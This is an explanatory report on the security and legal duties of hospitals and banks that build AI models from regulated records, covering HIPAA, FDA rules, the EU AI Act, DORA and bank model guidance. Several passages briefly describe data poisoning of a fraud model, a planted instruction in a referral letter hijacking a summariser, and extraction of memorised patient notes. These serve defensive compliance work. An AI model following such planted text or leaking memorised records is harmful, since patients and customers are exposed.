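# Security requirements for AI development in healthcare and finance

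## Regulated data, secure environments and the two kinds of failure

Hospitals, insurers and banks must by law protect the records they hold about people. Many now also use these records to build AI systems, such as a model that learns from past patients' records to predict which current patients may get worse, or one that learns from past card payments to identify new ones that look fraudulent. The legal duty also covers the copies of the records a project makes, and often the finished model.

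Regulated data are personal health or financial records that the law requires their holder to protect. The law varies by place and sector. In the United States, the HIPAA Security Rule covers electronic health information held by providers, insurers and their contractors. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both health and financial records, because it defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (October 2026) that member states want to keep that definition in a pending reform.

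Removing names from data does not necessarily make it anonymous. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Under the draft, a person is identifiable if someone could tell them apart from others by means reasonably likely to be used, and a combination of a few ordinary attributes may be enough. If a hospital can identify the patients in a file, the file is also personal data for any contractor that processes it on the hospital's behalf, even if the contractor could not name any of them.

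Security specialists work toward three aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the data. Integrity means that data and systems stay correct and that nobody changes them without authority. Availability means that people can use them when they need to. These aims can conflict. For example, locking a doctor out of a system after three wrong passwords protects confidentiality but reduces availability. With AI, integrity also has to cover the model's behaviour, since a model can give wrong answers while every server appears to be working normally.

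### Two example projects

Suppose a hospital group wants to build two systems from its one million clinical notes. One is a deterioration predictor, which reads a ward patient's record and estimates the chance that the patient will become seriously ill within the next day. The other is a note summariser, a language model that condenses a long record into a page for the doctor taking over. Both learn from the same notes, but the summariser has many more ways to leak patient information because it returns text rather than a number.

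Suppose also that a bank trains a fraud model on its card transactions. The model scores each new payment just before the bank decides whether to approve it, so a wrong score can lead the bank to approve a fraudulent payment or decline a legitimate one.

Both projects are plausible. *A world first* (2026), an article from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system among the worked cases in ETSI's guide to AI security.

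### Where the data end up

A project of this kind spreads regulated data over at least seven places.

| Place | Hospital group | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | One million notes, with names, dates and diagnoses in free text | Card transactions, with labels for confirmed fraud |
| Intermediate files | Cleaned extracts, samples on an engineer's disk | Tables of each customer's average spending, test extracts |
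| Model weights | Traces of particular notes, sometimes whole passages | Spending patterns, possibly traces of unusual customers |
| Prompts and other inputs | The record a doctor wants summarised | The payment awaiting a score |
| Retrieved documents | Earlier letters and test results that the system fetches | The customer's recent payments |
| Outputs | Summaries, and risk scores beside a patient's name | Fraud scores, alerts to investigators |
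| Logs | Prompts and summaries that engineers keep for debugging | Time, amount and card number of every scored payment |

Teams can easily protect the training set but overlook intermediate files, outputs and logs. Intermediate files tend to pile up without anyone deciding to keep them. Outputs can contain health information even though no clinician wrote them, such as a 70% risk of deterioration beside a patient's name. More detailed logs are more useful to investigators, but a log of full prompts is also a second store of patient records. Deleting a note from the hospital's main system may therefore leave its contents in several other places.

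The usual answer to this spread is a secure environment, also called a trusted research environment or secure processing environment. It is a closed computing system where approved people work on regulated data and nothing leaves without a check. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) describe a similar setup in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*. They trained a language model on identifiable primary care notes inside an access-controlled system, and no clinical text left it. To judge the results, they used a secure instance of a second, commercial model, approved for protected health information. They also kept real patient text out of their published examples.

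A secure environment can hold the training set, intermediate files and weights while the team builds the model. Once the hospital puts the summariser on its wards, prompts, retrieved documents, outputs and logs build up in its everyday systems, outside the secure environment. The weights move there too, so somebody has to decide whether they may leave.

### Why model weights are the unfamiliar case

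For most of the places in the table, an inspector can open the file and see whether a given patient is in it. This doesn't work for a model's weights, which are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts little by little until the model gives the right output most of the time. Searching the weights file for a patient's name will find nothing, but the patient's information may still be recoverable.

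The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is the fullest official treatment of the point. A model, the regulators write, does not usually contain records that anyone could isolate or link. It contains parameters that represent statistical relationships in the training data. But personal data may remain "absorbed" in those parameters, in a form that differs from the original and still lets someone get the original information out. The board therefore rejected the idea that a model is always anonymous once training is over. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions for every person in the training data:

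- the likelihood of extracting that person's data directly from the model is insignificant;
- so is the likelihood of obtaining the data through queries, whether or not the person asking meant to.

Regulators are to judge this case by case, and to assume at the outset that a model needs a thorough evaluation.

We still need to distinguish what a model has learned about people in general from what it has kept about one person. The EDPB's 2026 draft offers a test for anonymised data that also works for models. A tester produces the dataset or model twice, once with John Smith's record in the source data and once without, then tries to infer the same fact about Smith from each version. If the inference works equally well both times, it comes from the population at large. If it works only when the record was included, it comes from Smith's data. A bank that learns from old loans that people with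 certain attributes often default, and applies this to a new applicant, has revealed nothing about any past borrower.

Retraining a large model once per patient would be prohibitively expensive, but Ronaghi and colleagues ran a similar test on groups. They trained a model on 378,035 notes and compared patients in the training data with similar patients who were not. Given only public facts such as age and occupation, the model did no better on the first group than on the second, and its guesses at sensitive diagnoses were close to chance. Given the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, doctor and practice), it copied passages from the patient's own notes in 95.9% of its outputs, and it was clearly better at disclosing the diagnoses of patients it had trained on. The weights therefore held some information about those individuals, but they were not an archive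 of the notes, since 36% of the copied text was template wording such as "negative for chest pain". The experiment is probably close to a worst case, because the notes still contained names and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis. The researchers present it as proof that such leakage can happen, not as an estimate of how much to expect elsewhere.

For the hospital group, the summariser is the obvious concern. The predictor reveals much less through its scores, but anyone who obtains the weights file can study more than the scores, and the EDPB wants evaluations to consider that direct access. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) examines the same risk in models that learn from sequences of medical codes rather than free text, where it may persist even after legal de-identification. The cautious default is to treat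 weights as regulated data until someone has shown that they are not.

### How securing AI differs from securing ordinary software

Much of the work of securing an AI system is the same as for other software, since it too relies on servers, accounts, passwords and suppliers. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is therefore an addendum to a code for software in general. It is voluntary and has 13 principles, covering the system from design to disposal. It lists four things that set AI apart: data poisoning, "model obfuscation" (undefined, but presumably the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers), indirect prompt injection, and differences in how organisations manage data.

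Most of this follows from the fact that a model gets its behaviour from data, through training, whereas programmers write the behaviour of ordinary software as instructions that other programmers can read. Anyone who can alter the bank's transaction records can therefore alter what its fraud model does without changing any code, so the bank has to secure the training data too. Repair is also different because there is rarely a faulty line to correct. The team may have to retrain the model, which can change it in unintended ways. Under the code of practice, developers should treat a major update as a new version and repeat security testing. Language models add another difficulty because they take in instructions and the material to work on as the same stream of text. If someone plants a sentence in a referral letter, the summariser may follow it as a command.

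The code also has a provision for something close to a secure environment. Developers are to build and tune models in dedicated, technically separated environments where each user has only the access their job requires. Non-public training data may be present only in these environments. The provision does not include a check on what leaves them, although developers should separately test whether users could reconstruct training data from a model's outputs.

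The code's "shall" requirements bind only organisations that choose to follow it, and academics who build systems purely for research fall outside its scope. The code would cover the hospital group as a developer, system operator and data custodian. It is now the basis of a European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which has the same 13 principles and nearly the same wording. Evidence that following either document prevents incidents is hard to find. The UK government reports that 80% of respondents to its consultation endorsed the plan, but that figure measures only how acceptable they found it.

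### Attacks and errors

A deliberate attack is carried out by someone who wants the data, a wrong answer or an outage, while an unintentional error comes from something like a wrong setting, a mislabelled file or a careless update. European regulators give this difference little weight when they assess whether data are safe. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB gives the example of a research institute listing who might obtain a table of patient data. The list includes both people who hack in and steal it and people who receive it through human error. The board also warns against relying on the absence of a motive, since accidents and negligence can expose people too.

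Confidentiality at the hospital group can fail through an attack or by accident. In the attack, someone steals a data scientist's password, copies the summariser's weights and spends a month at home querying it about named patients, with no limit on the number of queries. In the accident, an engineer switches on full logging to find a bug and forgets to switch it off. For six weeks, every record that passes through the summariser is saved in a log that the whole support desk can open.

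At the bank, a gang might attack integrity through data poisoning. It runs hundreds of small payments through a shop it controls and never disputes them, so the bank labels them genuine and the next version of the fraud model learns to treat similar payments as safe. An error can do comparable damage. If a payment processor switches from sending amounts in euros to sending them in cents, the model treats a 40-euro lunch as a 4,000-euro purchase. The bank would notice that mistake quickly because many cards would be declined, but a clock that is an hour off might distort the scores for months.

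Availability failures are more visible. If ransomware encrypts the servers that run the deterioration predictor, the wards lose their alerts. The same happens if an expired security certificate stops the predictor from connecting to the records system.

A real incident can involve both an error and an attack, as when a thief finds the forgotten log. In one of the EDPB's examples, a media company has let its network security go out of date, which would allow hackers to reach the information that re-identifies people in an otherwise anonymous file.

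Because attacks and accidents do such similar damage, one control often protects against both. An access log records which account opened which file, and when. It can show someone using the stolen password at three in the morning, or forty support staff opening a file full of patient notes. A rollback copy is a saved earlier version of the model and its data that the team has reason to think is sound. Restoring it can undo a poisoned update or a botched one. Both controls work whether or not the harm was deliberate, which is useful because the team usually does not know this when it discovers a problem. If the bank's model starts to miss fraud, criminals may have tampered with its training data, or customers may have changed how they shop. The UK government covers both causes in one provision, which says operators should analyse their logs for unexpected behaviour, "such as due to data drift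 or data poisoning".

The overlap has limits because attackers, unlike errors, react to controls. An intruder may well try to delete the log of the intrusion, and ransomware that reaches the backups leaves nothing to roll back to. The UK government expects developers to discover poisoned training data only after training, if at all, and by then the most recent backups may be poisoned too. The bank therefore needs some backups from before its last retraining, in storage that its everyday accounts cannot write to, and an access log that the people it records cannot edit.

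## Establishing what health rules require of an AI project

Keeping access logs and old backups is a sensible precaution for the hospital group. The law may also require it, depending on who holds the notes, whether the notes are ePHI (electronic protected health information), whether the finished tool is a medical device, and where people will use it. The team should settle these questions in that order before copying any data, since the rules may apply to the copying itself.

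### Who holds the data

The main US health privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces HIPAA's Security Rule, which applies to health plans, most healthcare providers, clearinghouses that pass data between the two, and business associates, the outside firms that handle electronic protected health information (ePHI) for any of them. Whether HIPAA covers health information therefore depends partly on who holds it. A blood test result in a hospital's database is ePHI, but HIPAA does not cover the copy a patient types into a fitness app that has no link to a provider or insurer.

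Some holders of health data are harder to classify. An employer that sponsors a health plan may receive claims data from it, but the employer is not directly liable under the Security Rule, as HHS explained in a January 2025 proposal. It has to do only what the plan's documents require, even if it trains a cost-prediction model on the claims. A bank that only processes a card payment to a clinic is also outside HIPAA, although the payment may reveal something about the customer's health.

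The hospital group is a provider, so the rule applies to it. A contractor that trains the summariser on the group's notes is a business associate, as is a cloud company that stores those notes. Both must comply with the rule directly as well as under a contract with the group.

### Whether the data are ePHI

ePHI is individually identifiable health information that someone stores or sends electronically. A million clinical notes with names and dates in the text plainly qualify. The group could take the notes out of the category by de-identifying them to HIPAA's standard, though free text makes that difficult.

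It is less obvious whether HIPAA covers what the project makes from the notes. HHS addressed this in the 2025 document, after a federal advisory committee recommended that it clarify how HIPAA applies to AI. It wrote that HIPAA protects ePHI "in AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a regulated entity maintains for covered functions, which are broadly the activities that make it a provider, insurer or clearinghouse. HHS presented this as a description of the existing rules rather than a proposed change, so the statement does not depend on what happens to the proposal. An explanatory passage carries less legal weight than the text of a rule, but a hospital that ignored it would be taking a risk, because HHS investigates hospitals for HIPAA violations.

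HHS did not provide a test for whether a model contains ePHI, although the EDPB provided one for personal data. HHS said only that generative tools have reproduced names and personal information from their training data, and warned that training on patient data could lead to disclosures that HIPAA forbids. The hospital group should therefore treat the summariser's weights as ePHI until it has tested the summariser.

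### What the Security Rule requires now

HHS published the Security Rule in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, so it contains nothing specific to AI. The current text is *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. Regulated entities must keep all the ePHI they handle confidential, intact and available, whether they produced it themselves or got it from someone else. They must also protect it against threats they can reasonably anticipate, guard against uses that HIPAA's Privacy Rule does not permit, and make sure their staff comply. The rule does not prescribe products, but an organisation choosing security measures must consider its size and capabilities, its existing systems, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks.

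Everything else depends on the risk analysis, an "accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to ePHI. HHS guidance lists the elements it must include. The hospital group's analysis would go roughly as follows.

1. Find all the ePHI, including copies on engineers' disks, in logs and with suppliers.
2. List the threats and the weaknesses they could act on.
3. Record which security measures exist and whether people use them properly.
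4. Estimate how likely each threat is to act on each weakness, and how much harm would follow.
5. Give each combination a risk level, and list what the group will do about it.
6. Write all of this down, and repeat it when things change.

HHS defines a threat as the potential to "accidentally trigger or intentionally exploit" a weakness, and its examples include both network attacks and mistaken deletions. A risk analysis is therefore incomplete if it covers attacks, such as the use of a stolen password, but omits accidents, such as an engineer forgetting to switch off a debugging log.

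The guidance does not fix a formula for the risk level, but it suggests averaging likelihood and impact. If the group scores both from 1 to 5, the forgotten log might get 4 for likelihood and 3 for impact, and theft of the summariser's weights 2 and 5. Both average 3.5. An event that scores 1 and 5 averages 3, the same as one that scores 3 and 3, although the first could be a catastrophe and the second a nuisance. Multiplying the scores would give those two events 5 and 9, which ranks the catastrophe lower. Keeping both scores visible in the record is safer than ranking risks by a single number.

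The next step after the analysis is risk management, in which the group must put in place measures that reduce the risks to a "reasonable and appropriate level". The rule sorts safeguards into administrative ones (policies, training, contingency plans), physical ones (buildings, workstations, disks) and technical ones (access control, audit records, authentication). Each safeguard is based on a standard, which is always binding. Many standards also have more detailed measures, which the rule labels "required" or "addressable".

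| Measure in the rule | Status | What it could mean for the hospital's project |
|---|---|---|
| Unique user identification | Required | Each data scientist has a personal account, with no shared research login |
| Review of system activity | Required | Someone regularly reads the access logs of the training system |
| Data backup plan | Required | The group can retrieve exact copies of the notes |
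| Clearing media before re-use | Required | Staff wipe a training server's disks before another project gets them |
| Encryption of stored ePHI | Addressable | The group encrypts the training set, extracts and weights |
| Check that ePHI is unaltered | Addressable | The system compares digital fingerprints of the notes before each training run |
| Ending access when staff leave | Addressable | A departing contractor's account closes the same day |
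| Testing of contingency plans | Addressable | The wards rehearse a day without the predictor |

An organisation must carry out every required measure. For an addressable measure, it must assess whether the measure is reasonable and appropriate in its own setting. If so, it must adopt the measure. If not, it must document why and adopt an equivalent alternative if one is reasonable and appropriate. HHS stresses that addressable does not mean optional, although the wording allows for cases where neither the measure nor any alternative is reasonable.

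In practice, an AI project may have little room to leave ePHI unencrypted. HHS wrote in 2025 that most software now has encryption built in, that affordable solutions exist for the rest, and that regulated entities should already be encrypting ePHI in most circumstances. An investigator would probably not accept a memo arguing that encrypted disks slow down training.

Although the rule predates modern AI, some of its wording fits AI well. The access control standard covers "persons or software programs", so the summariser itself should be able to open only the records it has permission to use. Organisations must also re-evaluate their security when their operations change, such as when they introduce a new model on the wards.

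The Security Rule applies less well when a model is simply wrong. It defines integrity as data not having been "altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". Planting false notes in the training set violates integrity in this sense. But if the predictor becomes less accurate because the hospital has started admitting older patients, nobody has altered anything without authority, and the rule does little to address the problem. Duties about accuracy come mainly from the rules on devices and AI.

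### What the 2025 proposal would add, and why it is not law

HHS wrote in the proposal that an organisation's risk analysis of an AI tool must consider, among other things, the type and amount of ePHI the tool accesses, who receives the data, and who receives the output. These would differ between the hospital's two projects. The predictor might need only vital signs and test results, while the summariser needs whole records, and a doctor could paste its output into a letter. HHS again based this requirement on the existing duty to analyse risk. It also endorsed the advisory committee's view that organisations should analyse an AI system's risks throughout its life, and recommended the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework as a resource.

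Each regulated entity would face a new explicit requirement to keep a written inventory of its technology assets. HHS would expect the inventory to include any AI software that creates, receives, maintains, transmits or otherwise interacts with ePHI, even if the software only used ePHI during training. Organisations would also have to map how ePHI moves through their systems. HHS argued that nobody can do a thorough risk analysis today without such an inventory, so the hospital group has good reason to make one now. A list of the seven places where a project's data end up would be a reasonable first draft of the map.

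The proposal covers much more than AI. It would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and, with limited exceptions, make encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to the password) mandatory.

These changes are only a proposal, although many web pages describe them as final. HHS had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026. It has since moved the date to July 2027 and changed the status from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. LeadingAge, which represents providers of services to older people, says an agency uses that status when it expects no regulatory action within 12 months. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers suspect that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts of the proposal. The delay follows heavy opposition, including a letter from more than 100 provider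 organisations, described in Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. HHS itself estimated the first-year cost at about $9 billion.

On 4 November 2026, makers of health record software still expected either a final HIPAA security rule or a second proposal, according to the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). They objected that HHS would require encryption to meet "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, which would leave organisations to guess what compliance means.

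A newer HIPAA rule, which HHS published on 19 November 2026, could add to the confusion. It takes effect on 19 January 2027 but amends the Privacy Rule, as the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, confirmed in its 3 December report, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The 2013 text still governs security, and HHS states in its *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* that the current rule remains in effect while it works on the new one. If a final Security Rule appeared in July 2027, the proposed timetable of 60 days before it takes effect and another 180 days to comply would put the deadline in February or March 2028.

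### Whether the product is a medical device

HIPAA protects patient records, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates the AI tool itself if it is a medical device. Under US law, software alone can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosis, treatment or prevention. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, but only if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

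The deterioration predictor probably fails that condition. It condenses a record into a single percentage, and a nurse with minutes to act has little chance to retrace how it produced that number. The case that the summariser falls outside FDA's rules is stronger, provided it only restates what is in the record. The group should reassess this if it later lets the summariser suggest diagnoses.

For devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets cybersecurity duties. They fall on whoever applies to FDA for permission to market the device. The applicant must:

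- submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after release, including a way for outsiders to report them;
- design and maintain the device so that there is reasonable assurance it is secure, and issue updates both on a regular cycle and urgently when a critical flaw appears;
- supply a software bill of materials, which is a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components inside the product.

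In June 2025, FDA updated its guidance on cybersecurity in medical devices to cover these duties. The guidance describes the evidence FDA hopes to see, including a threat model (an account of who might attack the device and how), diagrams of the system's security design, and test results, including those from simulated attacks. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who departs from it should expect questions. In a January 2025 draft on devices with AI, FDA also suggested that makers consider data poisoning, theft of the model, inputs designed to fool it, leaks of training data, and loss of performance over time. This list includes ordinary errors as well as attacks, so it covers some of what the Security Rule leaves out. FDA also allows makers to agree with it in advance on plans for later changes to a model.

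A hospital that builds a predictor for its own wards may not think of itself as a manufacturer and may never have applied to FDA. It should ask the agency or specialist counsel whether FDA's device requirements apply before the design is fixed, since a component list or a threat model is much easier to produce during development than afterwards. Even with FDA authorisation, the hospital would still have to meet all its HIPAA duties, including protecting the ePHI that passes through the device.

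### Where people will use it

Some US states have their own security rules for health information. Outside the United States, the largest addition is the EU's AI Act of 2024. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act (2026), the Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market or into service there, wherever they are based. It can also apply when only the system's output is used in the EU. An American hospital group that licensed its predictor to a clinic in Dublin would be a provider under it.

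Article 15 contains the Act's main security requirements for high-risk AI systems. They must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. Robustness means resilience against errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example through backup systems. If a system keeps learning, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training. Where appropriate, providers must have cybersecurity measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

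The article covers both attacks and mistakes, and it makes accuracy a legal duty in a way that the Security Rule does not. But it sets no figures, so a provider has to work out what level of accuracy is appropriate for a predictor that warns of deterioration. The technical standards meant to help are late.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. One is to be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside body to assess it. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs such an assessment under the EU's medical device law, so the predictor would probably qualify. The other is to have a use that the Act lists in its Annex III. For finance, the list includes:

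- AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score;
- AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

The creditworthiness entry excludes AI that detects financial fraud, so it does not bring the bank's fraud model under Article 15, though it would bring in a model that the same bank used to decide on loans. The insurance entry does not cover a motor insurer's pricing model.

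None of these systems has to meet Article 15 yet. The original date for stand-alone high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, and older guides still give it. In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring and insurance, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

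The amendment leaves some uncertainty for makers of medical devices. It moved machinery to a part of the Act where most requirements apply only through the product's own law, but left medical devices where they were. It also lets the Commission lift particular AI Act requirements where a product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the two sets of rules apply together. Products that meet the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on digital products, count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements to the extent that their declaration of conformity covers those requirements. Medical devices fall outside that law, so the hospital group can't rely on this provision.

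Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the requirements unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit model for years. Providers and users of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same, which could affect public hospitals.

### The hospital group's duties

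Suppose the group operates only in the United States, trains both models itself on a rented cloud system, and may later license the predictor to the Dublin clinic. It is a provider, its notes are ePHI, the predictor is probably a device and the summariser probably is not. Its main duties are then:

- **Before copying the notes:** confirm that the Privacy Rule permits this use, extend the risk analysis to both projects, and sign a business associate contract with the cloud company.
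- **While building:** apply the Security Rule's safeguards to the training set, the intermediate files and, as a precaution, the weights. Document the reasons wherever the group does not adopt an addressable measure.
- **Before the wards use either model:** repeat the risk analysis to cover the everyday systems in which the models will run.
- **While the models run:** review activity records, keep backups and an emergency plan, respond to security incidents, and report breaches within HIPAA's deadlines.
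- **For the predictor:** settle its device status with FDA. If the group has to apply for authorisation, prepare the vulnerability plan, the security evidence and the component list.
- **For Dublin:** comply with the GDPR and EU medical device law from the start, and plan for Article 15 from 2 August 2028.

The group must keep each Security Rule document for six years from the date it was written or last in effect, whichever is later. No rule in force expressly requires an AI inventory, so it is not on the list, but the first duty is hard to carry out without one.

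### What the sector council's framework adds

These duties define what the hospital has to achieve but mostly leave open who inside the organisation should do what. To help with this, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body whose cybersecurity group has almost 500 member organisations, published a guide to governing the cybersecurity of AI in June 2026, announced in *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The guide covers systems ranging from simple predictive models to agents, which can take actions on their own. It explicitly addresses data poisoning, drift (a loss of accuracy as data or the world change) and attacks designed to fool a model, none of which appears in the Security Rule. It covers clinical safety and ethics only where they relate to cybersecurity, and the council advises organisations to run a broader AI governance programme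 alongside it.

The council intends readers to use the guide with its April 2026 guide to AI suppliers, and it also maintains a glossary of AI terms. The glossary may be useful because the hospital's lawyers, doctors and engineers can sign a contract or approve a risk analysis without noticing that they mean different things by "model" or "training data".

The AI guide is voluntary, because the council is an advisory body with no power to make rules. Following it might still help a hospital with regulators. HHS already recognises cybersecurity practices that the council helped to produce through the 405(d) programme, set up under a 2015 law. But that programme has issued nothing new since 2024, according to the EHR Association, so the AI guide is not part of it, and HHS may not give it the same recognition.

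## Establishing what financial rules require of an AI project

Banks, like hospitals, have to distinguish binding rules from advice, and this is harder for banks because the same agencies issue both. Security rules require a bank to protect its customers' records however it uses them. Separate guidance describes how a careful bank checks its models, such as those that produce fraud or credit scores, but a bank can depart from that guidance without breaking any law.

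### The US duty to protect customer records

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 requires US financial institutions to protect their customers' personal information. Congress left the details to whichever agency oversees the institution, so two lenders with identical AI projects may have to follow different rules.

The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) Safeguards Rule covers financial businesses that bank regulators don't oversee, such as mortgage companies, payday lenders, tax preparers and many fintech firms. The FTC made the rule much more specific in 2021, and most of the new requirements took effect in June 2023. A company must put one qualified person in charge of security, assess its risks in writing and base its safeguards on that assessment. Companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these requirements, including the written assessment.

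The rule's limit on keeping data complicates AI projects. A company must dispose of customer information within two years of last using it to serve that customer, unless it has a legal duty or a legitimate business reason to keep it. A lender that wants to train a credit model on ten years of closed loans therefore needs such a reason and should write it down. The possibility of training an unspecified model in the future is probably too vague a reason.

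Banks instead follow the Interagency Guidelines Establishing Information Security Standards. The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued them in 2001. A bank must have a written security programme that its board approves. It must also consider a list of measures, including encryption and access controls, and adopt those that are appropriate. These measures resemble HIPAA's addressable ones, and a large bank would have similar trouble justifying a decision to leave a training set unencrypted.

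Although these standards are called guidelines, a regulator can order a bank that falls short of them to submit a plan to correct the problem, and can then enforce the plan. In August 2026, the OCC and FDIC wrote in a newer rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), that failing to conform with guidelines does not count as a violation of banking law. Their example was a different set of guidelines, on general safety and soundness. The same reasoning may extend to the security standards, but the power to demand a plan comes from a separate part of the law.

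### New York's Part 500

The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to the businesses the department licenses, including state-chartered banks, insurers, mortgage companies and the New York branches of foreign banks. It does not apply to national banks, though it does apply to a state-licensed insurer in the same corporate group as one. It also covers health information, so a New York health insurer may have to protect the same training set under both Part 500 and HIPAA.

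The department adopted the regulation in 2017 and tightened it in 2023, with the last changes taking effect in November 2025. A company must review its risk assessment every year and whenever a change in its business or technology materially changes its cyber risk. Connecting a language model to customer files could easily be such a change. Each year the company's most senior executive and its head of security must sign either a certificate that the company materially complied or an admission that it did not, which gives them a personal reason to ask what the data science team is doing.

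In October 2024, the department published guidance on AI, which adds no requirements but explains how the existing ones apply. Much of it concerns criminals who use AI, for instance to imitate a customer's voice. The rest concerns a company's own systems. The department advises companies to:

- list every information system that uses or relies on AI;
- collect and keep no more personal information than they need, since AI projects tend to gather large amounts of it in one place;
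- watch for unusual queries that might be attempts to extract personal information from an AI tool;
- consider blocking staff from pasting such information into public AI tools.

### DORA in the European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025. It directly binds about 20 kinds of financial business, including banks, insurers, payment firms and investment firms. It concerns a firm's ability to withstand and recover from IT failures, so it protects availability and integrity as much as confidentiality, and it covers all the firm's data rather than only personal data. It also imposes detailed duties concerning suppliers.

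DORA has no special rules for AI because it treats an AI system like any other technology. Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, published non-binding guidance in December 2025 on applying DORA to AI. Most of what a project team needs is in technical standards that the European Commission adopted in 2024, and two of their provisions directly concern training.

If a firm can't encrypt data during processing, it must process the data in a separated and protected environment or take equivalent measures. Training usually works on unencrypted data in memory, so this rule comes close to legally requiring a secure environment.

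The other provision allows firms to store live data in development and test systems only in anonymised, pseudonymised or randomised form, apart from approved exceptions for specific tests over limited periods. The drafters presumably had ordinary software testing in mind. A fraud model needs real spending patterns, and a bank may retrain it every month, which is hard to describe as a specific test. The bank can avoid most of this problem by replacing names and card numbers with codes before training, since the model rarely needs the originals.

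The table sets out what the four texts demand in the areas that matter most to an AI project.

| | Safeguards Rule | US bank security standards | New York Part 500 | DORA and its technical standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Keep an inventory; encrypt customer information in storage and in transit | Assess risks to customer information; consider encryption; dispose of data properly | Keep an inventory; encrypt; dispose of data no longer needed | Identify and classify all information assets; encrypt according to classification |
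| **Access** | Give each user only what the job needs; use multi-factor authentication | Consider access controls, split duties and background checks | Same as the Safeguards Rule, plus a yearly review of access rights | Limit access to what is needed; review rights every six months for critical functions |
| **Testing** | Monitor continuously, or run a simulated attack yearly and scan for weaknesses every six months | Test key controls as often as the risk warrants, using independent people to run or review the tests | Run a simulated attack yearly, from inside and outside the network | Test systems behind critical functions yearly; selected firms face a realistic attack exercise at least every three years |
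| **Logs** | Record what authorised users do; detect unauthorised use and tampering | Consider systems that detect attacks and intrusions | Keep security audit trails for three years, and records that can reconstruct material transactions for five | Log access, changes and network traffic; protect logs from tampering; synchronise clocks |

The requirement to synchronise clocks guards against a bank's fraud scores gradually becoming inaccurate because one clock is an hour off. None of the four texts mentions model weights, but they protect information regardless of file type. If someone can recover account details from a model, the bank should therefore protect its weights as carefully as the accounts.

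Most of the tests in the table examine systems rather than models. A bank could withstand every simulated attack while its fraud model missed half the fraud. US regulators address poor model performance mainly through guidance.

### SR 26-2, the guidance on models

For 15 years, the main US guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, a 2011 letter from the Federal Reserve. Lawyers at Davis Polk say the industry widely saw it as too prescriptive, yet unclear in important places. On 17 April 2026, the three bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC issued the same text as Bulletin 2026-13. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's handbook on the subject and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

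The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. A smaller bank may still find it relevant if it relies on many models or complex ones, or if it does business that is unusual for a community bank.

The new text also narrows the definition of "model" to complex quantitative techniques that are based on statistical, economic or financial theory and produce numerical estimates from input data. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and it also covered methods based on mathematical theories. The new text expressly excludes simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet that adds up balances, and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it, such as a program that blocks a card after three wrong PINs. A program that estimates the probability of fraud from past transactions does count as a model.

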